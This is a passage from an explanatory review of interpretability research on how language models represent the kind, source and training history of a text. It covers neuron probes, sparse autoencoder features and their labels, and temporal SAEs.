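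For each of six text generators, Blicharz and Grunwald found 45 to 62 entries, out of 9,216, that their probes repeatedly selected. Probes restricted to these entries were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes that used all 9,216. But when the researchers replaced the selected entries with their averages, the full probes stayed nearly as accurate, so the remaining entries must have carried much the same information.

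They also copied the selected entries from machine-written texts into human-written ones. This changed their probe's classification in 1% to 8% of cases, at least ten times as often as copying random entries. They describe the selected entries as sufficient to drive the classification, which seems too strong because it stayed the same in more than 90% of cases. The test also measured only the probe's output and not BERT's word predictions, so it does not show that BERT uses the information.

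### How model size changes the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes by training probes on between 1 and 256 neurons. In larger models, probes needed fewer neurons to identify programming languages well. The number needed for parts of speech changed very little. Some context features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, and many others stayed the same or changed without an obvious pattern.

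They suggest that new dedicated neurons appear in larger models because these models have room for properties that matter less often, and that larger models can also replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones. In their example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capitals, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

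The second process can make a larger model look worse on a single-neuron probe. Suppose that instead of one patent neuron, the larger model has one for chemical patents and one for mechanical patents, each with perfect precision and covering half the collection. Either neuron alone has a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%, while a probe that uses both neurons has an F1 of 100%. A lower single-neuron score therefore does not mean that the model has lost the distinction between patents and other text. Enlarging a sparse dictionary splits broad features in a similar way.

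Because the seven models differ mainly in size, this comparison can't show whether unrelated models develop the same neurons.

### Probes in newer models

More recent probes mostly target properties close to source, such as register, topic or author. The cleanest test of source itself uses artificial text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences from 32 grammars. Each grammar builds a sequence in five steps, using one of two rule sets at each step, so five yes-or-no labels identify the grammar. All the grammars share the same symbols and the text has no topic, so the only thing to detect is which grammar produced it.

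They trained small 12-layer models to predict the next symbol, then trained linear probes to recover the labels from the models' activations. Models trained without labels still represented the grammar, and the probes became more accurate as the models processed more of the sequence. A predictor that accumulates evidence about its source, as in the Bayesian formula in the first section, should behave this way.

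Higuchi and colleagues also trained models with the labels in front of half their training sequences. When no label was present, these models were worse at inferring the grammar than models trained without labels. Probes on models trained with three or five of the labels were near chance after five symbols, though most of the gap closed after 50 or 100. The difference affected what the models wrote. Given five symbols to continue, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while a model trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two scored 82% and 83%. Models seem to learn to infer the source early in a text when nothing else supplies it.

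Probe results are harder to interpret on real text. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) probed Mistral-7B for text categories, again using activations averaged over each passage. The best F1 was 0.98 on passages in five categories (instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative and code) and 0.71 on eight broad registers from the CORE web corpus.

The lower figure is probably the better guide. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral wrote the passages in the first set, GPT-4 sorted them, and people removed mistakes. Text generated to fit a category should be more typical of it than text from the web, and code is easy to tell from everything else. People wrote the CORE pages for their own purposes, and many web registers overlap.

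As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random parameters, and the probes did worse. They take this as evidence that their probes do not rely on spurious correlations. But a trained model should also represent topic and vocabulary better than a random one, so the probes could still be relying on either. A word-count baseline, or a test on topics absent from the probes' training data, would be more informative.

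Their scores rose in deeper layers, but probing a deeper layer does not remove a confound. Devbunova found a format confound in evaluation probes that was about equally strong at all five layers she reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could identify an article's author, using 2,157 articles by 13 writers for *The Guardian*. Because all the articles come from one newspaper, the probe could not rely on differences between publications. In the later layers of the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter models, the probe identified the author every time. However, it was a three-layer network, which can learn more complex patterns than a linear probe can, and it may have relied on subject matter, since writers at the same newspaper often cover different subjects.

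"Domain" can also mean different things in different studies. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) reports that activations separate questions by domain in several model architectures. Its domains are fields of knowledge, so the result does not show that the models track where a text came from.

Text contains traces of its source beyond topic and genre. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes neural classifiers that identify which web dataset a passage belongs to, even though the datasets have similar origins and filtering. People do badly at this task. The classifiers seem to rely on small differences in formatting, vocabulary and content. Because the classifiers take text as input rather than a language model's activations, they show that a model could detect such traces,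 but not whether it has a neuron or direction for them.

### Source as training history

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that source neurons could help a model detect whether an input comes from its training distribution. But recognising that a text is a patent is different from recognising that this particular patent was in the training data. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Duan and colleagues tested the second task on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, comparing documents from The Pile that the models had trained on with documents held back from training. Methods based on the models' output probabilities did barely better than chance. Higher scores elsewhere came largely from comparing two sets of text that differed in other ways.

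Models retain some information about when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed this in *Fresh in Memory* by controlling the order of a model's training data. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born, and consistently replaced each name with a random string of characters. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

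They then asked the model about every string in the same words, for example "What does [string] mean?", and recorded its activations. For each group $i$, they averaged the activations into a centroid $c_i$. The difference between the first and last centroids, averaged over several runs and questions, gives a direction

$$v = \text{average of } (c_1 - c_6)$$

When projected onto this direction, the six centroids fell in exactly the order of training. The same direction worked for four separate fine-tuning runs with different strings, including two runs that were not used to compute it.

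Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a linear probe on individual strings, using 80% of those from the first and last groups. On the remaining 20%, the probe distinguished early strings from late ones with over 90% accuracy. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the oldest ones.

Unlike the earlier examples in this section, the text here contains no clue to the answer. The questions differ only in their random strings, which don't indicate when the model was trained on them. Nobody could sort the strings without access to the model or its training records, so the probe detects a relation between the text and this particular model. Consistent with this, probe accuracy fell to chance (50%) on a model without the fine-tuning and on a model trained on all six groups mixed together from the start.

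The direction's meaning is less certain. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end, which suggests that the direction tracks the latest exposure rather than the first. But giving a group 15 passes instead of five also moved it further toward that end. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

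The probe may partly detect how well the model knows each string, but this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a blog post, reports that activations in the later half of a model linearly encode the score it gives to the correct next token. If recently learned strings are easier to predict, the probe could be using this signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had tested a related idea by choosing early and late strings that matched on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched strings did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples. Matching on other measures, based on text the model went on to generate, lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

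With further fine-tuning, a model could also state with about 80% accuracy which of two training stages a new string came from, so this information can affect its output. It is not known whether models ever use it without such training.

The signal seems to depend on the people rather than on individual training examples. In another version of the experiment, the model was trained on every person in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. This is consistent with the weak results on recognising individual Pile documents.

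The experiments covered fine-tuning on artificial data, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training order may leave traces more widely. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of the first model's training data with the probabilities that the second model assigns to that data, and it works even after further fine-tuning. The test uses output probabilities, so it does not show whether ordinary training also produces a single direction for training order.

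## Features for kinds of text in sparse dictionaries

The searches in the previous section all began with a label, such as "patent" or "French". Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature responds to, and it is easy to settle on a plausible but wrong description.

### The 2023 one-layer dictionary

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of The Pile. They recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion tokens and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features to reconstruct those activations. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron.

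One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so it can't be used to identify any one of them. The dictionary's features are more specific. The announcement of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* lists separate features for legal language, HTTP requests, DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

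Some features for kinds of text are much narrower than a genre. In a larger dictionary for the same model, a series of features predicts the words "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The phrase is legal language, but it is common in open-source licences at the top of program files, and it probably appeared there many times in the model's training data. A researcher who compared court opinions with code might find that these features are associated with code.

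Several dialogue features respond to transcripts of IRC, an old internet chat system. When active, they make the model likely to produce a nickname in angle brackets followed by something like "lol ubuntu". Bricken and colleagues presume that The Pile contains many chat logs about Linux. These features could therefore respond to casual conversation, to the layout of chat logs or to one particular collection of logs.

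Some features for code respond to the parts of an HTML tag, variable names in capitals with underscores, and base64 strings (binary data written as text). Features for academic writing include some for mathematical and scientific prose, and one that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop after it. The "pone" feature is active on 0.02% of all tokens. It should detect scientific papers with high precision, but it responds to only one citation format.

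### Features for one word in one kind of text

A context feature here means one that responds to most tokens in a kind of text. Bricken and colleagues also found many features that respond to one token in one kind of text, such as a feature for "the" in mathematical prose. This feature is most active on "the", but it is also active on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows, and it raises the logits of words such as "denominator". In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

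They offer two explanations. One is that the SAE creates these features. Its sparsity penalty grows with each feature's activity, so a single feature for "the" in mathematics can incur a smaller penalty than separate features for "the" and mathematics that are active together.

The other explanation is that the model itself treats the combination as a unit, because this gives better predictions. If it had only the two separate features, the logit of each possible next token would be the sum of their contributions. The mathematics feature would raise the logits of all words common in mathematics, including words like "hence" that rarely follow "the". A feature for the combination can raise the logit of "denominator" without raising that of "hence". Bricken and colleagues think this explanation is at least partly right.

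Scores for whole documents can hide this difference, much as averages did for neurons. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in mathematical papers, and a feature fires on every one of those tokens and nothing else. If each token is scored separately, the feature detects mathematical papers with 100% precision but only 5% recall. If each document is scored by whether the feature fires anywhere in it, the feature looks nearly perfect, because almost every paper contains "the".

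### How a feature earns its label

Researchers can now search much larger models in the same way, since dictionaries for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models are public (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). Websites such as Neuronpedia show a label and examples for each feature. Language models usually write these labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model receives ten random phrases on which a feature fires and ten on which it does not, then briefly describes what the first ten share.

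Many methods label a feature using the texts where it is most active, which can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons seem to respond to one thing in their top examples and to several things at lower activations. They therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and examined examples from each.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5. The feature does not fire on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fires instead.

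A feature for Arabic script is unusually easy to check because a program can recognise the script from its characters. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, and point out that text about fantasy games has no such simple definition. Contracts and forum posts also lack one. To check a feature for these kinds of text, researchers mostly have to compare how often it fires in collections with known labels.

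Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the tokens in patents and 1% of other tokens, and patents make up 2% of all tokens. Its precision is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.0180}{0.0278} \approx 65\%$$

The patent feature is 90 times as likely to fire on a patent token as on any other token, but more than a third of the tokens it fires on come from other texts. As with the neuron for paper titles, a balanced test set would hide this, giving a precision of 99%. In a corpus where patents make up 0.2% of tokens, the precision would be 15%. A precision figure for a genre feature therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how common the genre was in the data.

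The false positives can also improve the label, for example if most of them come from engineering manuals. A low false-positive rate per token can still be a high rate per passage. If false positives were independent, a rate of 1% per token would put at least one in 92% of 256-token passages. They probably occur in clusters, so the actual share would be lower.

Another check is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude describe each feature, then use only that description to predict how active the feature would be on unseen tokens. Its predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. But each test passage was only nine tokens long. Nine tokens from a contract seldom show more than that the wording is legal, so such a test can hardly distinguish a feature for contracts from a feature for legal phrases.

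Automatic labels also tend to be too broad, as Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. For example, a feature might fire on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the feature will get the label "Tom", and the label will pass any test on the same data. Dugan and colleagues had language models turn a sample of labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the tokens on which the features fired. About half the labels were almost exactly right, and the others covered too much. For the same reason, a feature for one database's contracts could be mistaken for a feature for all contracts if the data included no other contracts.

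Some automatic labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### One feature or a pattern over many

A dictionary need not contain one feature for each type of document. For encyclopedia articles and forum posts, for example, the evidence comes from pairs of features. Jiang and colleagues ran 5,000 texts from The Pile through Llama 3.3 70B and read its activations with a dictionary of 65,536 features. They looked for pairs of features that often fire in the same documents even though their labels have little in common.

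Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers tended to occur with features for software, and features for biography with features for categories. The texts behind the first pair were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, and those behind the second were Wikipedia articles that ended in category lists. A pair of features can therefore indicate the source of a text even if neither feature is specific to that source. Because the researchers were searching for pairs, the result does not rule out a single Wikipedia feature elsewhere in the dictionary.

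In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns across a whole dictionary. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12, with an average of 41 features active per token. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 Pile documents, split these into blocks of 256, and recorded which features had an activation above 1 in each block. Two features count as firing together if they both fire anywhere in the same block, so the method detects features that occur in the same passage, even on different words.

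To measure how strongly two features go together, Li and colleagues mainly used the phi coefficient. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both features fire, $n_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. Then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Suppose that each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they were independent, they would fire together in about 10 blocks, and $\phi$ would be 0. If they fire together in 60, it is

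$$\phi = \frac{60 \times 860 - 40 \times 40}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 100 \times 900}} = \frac{50{,}000}{90{,}000} \approx 0.56$$

A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the two features agree, would be 82% for the independent pair and 92% for the related one. It separates the two pairs poorly because most of the agreement comes from blocks where neither feature fires.

Li and colleagues then used a standard clustering method to group features that had high phi coefficients with each other. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

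They based these descriptions on the Pile's source labels, which the clustering had not used. For each block in another run of 10,000 documents, they noted which group had the largest share of its features firing, and counted the results by source. Code and mathematics sources mostly activated the first group. Chat logs and parliamentary proceedings activated the dialogue group more, and research papers activated the scientific group more.

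Features in the same group also tend to have similar decoder directions. A classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. The SAE's only information about which features fire in the same documents came from the activations, so this suggests that the model's activation space is partly organised by kind of text.

It is less clear what defines each group. Scientific papers share subject matter as well as style, and Li and colleagues did not hold topic fixed. Parliamentary speeches and Linux chat messages are in very different registers, but both have named speakers who take turns, so their group may reflect dialogue or simply its layout. It may also reflect language, because the parliamentary collection is multilingual. The groups are also very broad, averaging more than 5,000 features each, and the researchers chose how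 many to have. With groups this broad, they could not have found a separate one for contracts or patents.

Li and colleagues conclude that it isn't obvious whether single features or groups of them are the right units to study. For kinds of text, both are probably useful. HTTP requests have a rigid form that one feature can capture, while a Wikipedia article may be recognisable only from its mixture of biography, neutral tone and category lists. A direct test would compare the performance of a probe using many SAE features with that of a probe using one, for each kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that more features helped on average, but most of their tasks didn't involve genre.

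### Comparing datasets

If the labels are accurate, they should help people describe how two collections of text differ. Jiang and colleagues tested this on collections with known differences. For each feature, they calculated the share of documents in each collection in which it fired, then selected the five features whose shares differed most. GPT-5 compared the labels of these features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one.

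The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone, but only the tone test is about register. The film texts were all short descriptions of films, so they belonged to one text genre and differed in plot. Film genres such as "action" and "romance" are closer to topics. For the tone test, one model answered the same questions in different tones, which held the topic fixed. The top feature for the casual answers was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". One of the top features for an "organized" tone had an indirectly related label, about moving between questions and answers in educational texts.

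SAE features also let researchers group texts while deliberately ignoring topic. Jiang and colleagues made 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. They could group the paragraphs by any one of these properties by keeping only the features whose labels mentioned it. Ordinary embedding vectors grouped the paragraphs by topic, much as Wettig and colleagues had found for web pages.

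Features can also distinguish a text that has a property from one that only mentions it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for outputs in which a model was stuck in a loop, an embedding model returned a text about loops, while their SAE method returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. A patent feature would need to make the same distinction to pass the test of the casual email about patent law.

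Their dictionary was trained on chats with AI models, and retrieval worked better on texts similar to the data used for training and labelling. The method also counts a document if a feature fires anywhere in it, which gives long documents more chances to be counted.

### Detecting machine-written text

Many clues that a text is machine-written lie in its register or layout. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers on features from Gemma-2-2B and also tested single features in separate domains. A few of these features worked across many domains, and their strong activations were associated with overly complex sentences, assertive claims, long introductions, repetition or formality.

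Other features separated machine-written from human-written text mainly in one domain, such as a feature for overcomplicated syntax in research papers and one for speculative links in Reddit posts. They don't identify the domain itself, and may be just as active elsewhere. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe another feature as responding to invented facts in Wikipedia-style articles. That label seems doubtful, since the feature could respond to the way a machine writes such articles, whether or not the facts are true.

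Their labels sometimes differed completely from those on Neuronpedia. The feature they associate with excessive complexity had a Neuronpedia label about mathematical expressions, and the one for assertive claims had a label about diabetes. Both labels for a feature could be partly right if it responds most strongly to one narrow subject and weakly to much else, as many neurons do.

Dugan and colleagues took SAE features from four layers of the same model and recorded each feature's highest activation in a document. A linear classifier trained on these values generalised better to a new distribution than a version of Gemma that they had fine-tuned for the task. On test data similar to the training data, the linear classifier had an F1 of 91.4 and the fine-tuned model 98.0. On their hardest test set, which came from a different distribution, the linear classifier scored 88.9 and the fine-tuned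 model 75.2. A classifier built on more than 930 counts of punctuation, grammar and other stylistic traits scored 72.0.

The most important features in this SAE classifier responded to text such as HTML attributes and software licence boilerplate. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies more on a text's domain than on its style. It still generalises well, which is odd for a classifier with such shortcuts, and they leave the explanation to future work. When they kept only features whose labels predicted activations well, the classifier's F1 fell from 88.9 to 80.9, so some of the useful features were hard to describe.

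Their second dataset contained only peer reviews for two machine learning conferences, so genre and broad subject were the same throughout. Layout and casual or cautious wording were still enough to distinguish human reviews from AI-written ones, and every detector they trained was almost perfect. One feature, which fired on colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Features for "I" at the start of a sentence and for "seem" indicated a human reviewer.

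Dugan and colleagues also tested the labels by asking a language model to remove whatever a feature's label described from the text, then measuring how the activations changed. In peer reviews, the targeted feature changed more than four times as much as the others for the classifier described above (0.55 against 0.12 on a normalised scale). On the general dataset the difference was smaller (0.31 against 0.17). Researchers could test a supposed patent feature the same way, by rewriting a patent as a blog post with the same content.

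A detector can also succeed for a trivial reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. They had read the activations only at the last token of each text, which was more often a full stop in the machine-written texts and a space in the human ones.

### Plain probes as a baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem with an ordinary probe as well as with interpretable features, so the finding does not by itself show an advantage for the features. When they applied the probe to 2.8 million tokens from The Pile, it was most active on punctuation.

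Their main experiment is the test on 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues reviewed. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and linear probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then with the SAE probes included. The SAE probes were selected on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also did not improve results on average when training data was scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

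SAE probes often generalized worse when the data changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. A feature that seems to detect contracts in general could likewise be specific to contracts in English.

The main experiment used only the last token, which is not ideal for detecting properties of a whole text. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried each feature's highest activation across the text. The SAE probes then beat last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes were also trained to weight some tokens more than others, the share fell to 8.7%.

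The detection results above do not contradict this. Dugan and colleagues compared their SAE classifiers with a fine-tuned model, stylistic counts and existing detectors, but not with a linear probe on the original model's activations, which might have generalised just as well. Kuznetsov and colleagues did compare SAE features with plain activations, and the SAE features did better. However, their classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one entry at a time. This puts plain activations at a disadvantage, because single entries of the residual stream need not mean anything.

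Overall, the results fit Peng and colleagues' advice to reserve SAEs for properties nobody thought to label, such as the category lists in Wikipedia articles.

### Features from random models

A more basic objection is that a feature with a convincing label may reveal nothing about what the model learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters were replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then scored each label by judging whether it fitted the highlighted tokens in a set of passages.

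In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced each token given to a trained model with fresh random noise, scores fell to near chance, so scoring well required some consistent connection to the text.

A random model can provide that connection because it still receives a different vector for each token. An SAE could find a feature for "plaintiff" in such a model, with an accurate label. The feature would fire mostly in court opinions, so comparing sources would also make it look like a legal feature, even though the model had learned nothing about law.

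Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token type $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "plaintiff" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on 64 different tokens has an entropy of 6 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase, because most features still fired on only one or a few tokens.

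A context feature should have high entropy, so measuring entropy is a useful check, but it isn't enough alone. The features of the model that received random noise also had high entropy, and a feature for "the" in mathematical prose has low entropy even though it depends on context. To find a feature like that, researchers have to compare the same token in different texts, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "return".

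Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens. Others fired on parts of LaTeX documents or code, but the researchers could not find a sensible rule for which parts. Some features can therefore be largely confined to one kind of text even without training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version they fixed the encoder, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction. In others they fixed the decoder directions or kept them close to their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.69 when used as sparse probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

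The comparison is less damaging than it seems, because the label scores matched most closely when decoder directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common, so SAEs may be most likely to miss features for rare kinds of text.

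A feature may also match a kind of text by chance. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, and a set of that many random directions may include a few that happen to follow patents fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues found that even random neurons carried some information about the source of a text. Researchers who pick the best patent feature from a dictionary should therefore compare it with the best one from a random dictionary of the same size.

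## Features that stay active through a document

A feature for contracts should stay active from the first line to the signatures. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, without tracking which features were active on the previous token. It can still learn such a feature because each activation contains information about earlier text, but the way SAEs are trained makes this less likely.

### Why word-level features crowd out context

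Suppose an SAE can use 20 features per token, and its dictionary contains 25 that would improve the reconstruction of a typical token in a contract. If a feature that marks the text as a contract ranks 22nd on every token, the SAE always leaves it out. Over a 500-token contract, omitting this feature may add more total error than omitting the feature for any single word, because most words occur only a few times. But the SAE cannot store the signal once for the whole document, so including it would mean dropping a more useful feature on each of the 500 tokens.

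Word-level features can absorb a stronger context signal, as may have happened with Bricken and colleagues' features for "the" in different kinds of text. Suppose the activation for "party" in a contract is the sum of a word vector of length 3 and a perpendicular contract vector of length 1. Separate features for the word and the contract would reconstruct it exactly using two of the 20 places, but a single feature for "party" in contracts could do so using one.

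Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the underlying assumption explicit. Minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable feature activations under a particular prior. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at token $t$. This prior treats the features at one token as independent of those at the next, and expects about the same number of active features at every position. Language model activations fit neither assumption. On text from The Pile, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text. The activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's own activation.

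Lubana and colleagues also prove that a budget can be too small for the local shape of the activations, which forces an accurate SAE to represent some nearly identical activations with different sets of features. A context signal that changes smoothly could then pass from one feature to another within a sentence, so that no single feature stays active.

### The shuffled-sentence control

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long signals last in ordinary SAEs, using Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For a feature $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$, they computed the projection $p_j(t) = d_j \cdot x_t$ of each token's activation onto that direction. They then compared its value $\tau$ tokens after the feature fired with its value at the moment of firing:

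$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j]}$$

A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as when the feature fired, and 0 means it has returned to its average. The measure tracks a direction in the model's activations, so the signal can persist even if the feature does not fire again.

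Some persistence is unsurprising, since neighbouring words in a sentence are related. To measure how much depends on the document, Luo and colleagues built a shuffled control text by joining whole sentences from different Pile documents, so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same document. The signal decayed with token distance $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents, and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the shuffled text. At these rates, the signal at 64 tokens would be about 26% of its one-token value in natural documents and 2% to 3% in shuffled text.

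Features that fired earlier also helped reconstruct later activations, but only slightly. Adding the previous token's features removed 0.4% to 0.9% of the remaining error, while adding features from the shuffled text removed none.

So ordinary SAE directions do carry signals that last through a document. The control cannot identify what these signals represent, because shuffling removes everything that a document keeps constant: its subject, the people it mentions, its genre, register, layout and author. Mixing sentences from documents that share either a genre or a topic would be more informative. If the signals lasted through a mix of sentences from patents on unrelated inventions, but not through a mix of sentences about batteries from different kinds of text, they would depend on genre rather than topic.

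### Temporal SAEs: making neighbouring tokens agree

One remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for signals that last. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of about 16,000 features as "high-level" and left the other 80% as "low-level". Their loss asks for two reconstructions, one from the high-level features $f_H$ alone and one from all features $f$:

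$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t - W_H f_H(x_t) - b \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - W f(x_t) - b \rVert^2$$

The low-level features therefore learn to supply what the high-level ones miss. A second, contrastive loss makes the high-level features agree on adjacent tokens. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations for the later token in pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the loss is

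$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

plus the same expression with the earlier and later tokens exchanged. The total loss is the sum of $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $L_{\text{con}}$.

The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the previous token more than those of tokens in other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the SAE could minimize the loss by keeping the same features on everywhere. In a batch of four pairs, the expression above equals $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if every token has identical features, and 0.74 if features match within each pair and do not overlap between pairs.

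This comparison could make genre harder to capture. It treats two patents in the same batch as different texts, so the loss rises if their high-level features are similar. The loss therefore favours signals specific to one document, such as its subject, over signals shared by a whole class of documents. The reconstruction loss may offset this, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether it does.

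The contrastive loss reduced accuracy only slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs. To measure flicker, Bhalla and colleagues took each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. The average was 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. In Pythia-160M, the averages were 0.09 and 0.17.

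When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, they got the same result for Gemma but the opposite for Pythia, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. The high-level and low-level features also did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted, as measured by $R_j$. Reserving features for context evidently does not guarantee that they track it.

Bhalla and colleagues used probes to test what the features represent, mostly on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes used the features active on a single token to predict the exam subject, the particular question or the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than standard SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and FineFineWeb, a web corpus sorted into fine-grained domains.

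These results are mainly about topic. Every MMLU text is an exam question, so genre and source are almost constant while the subject varies. Wikipedia articles also share a genre and a source. FineFineWeb pages probably vary more in genre, but a probe could predict their domain from subject matter alone.

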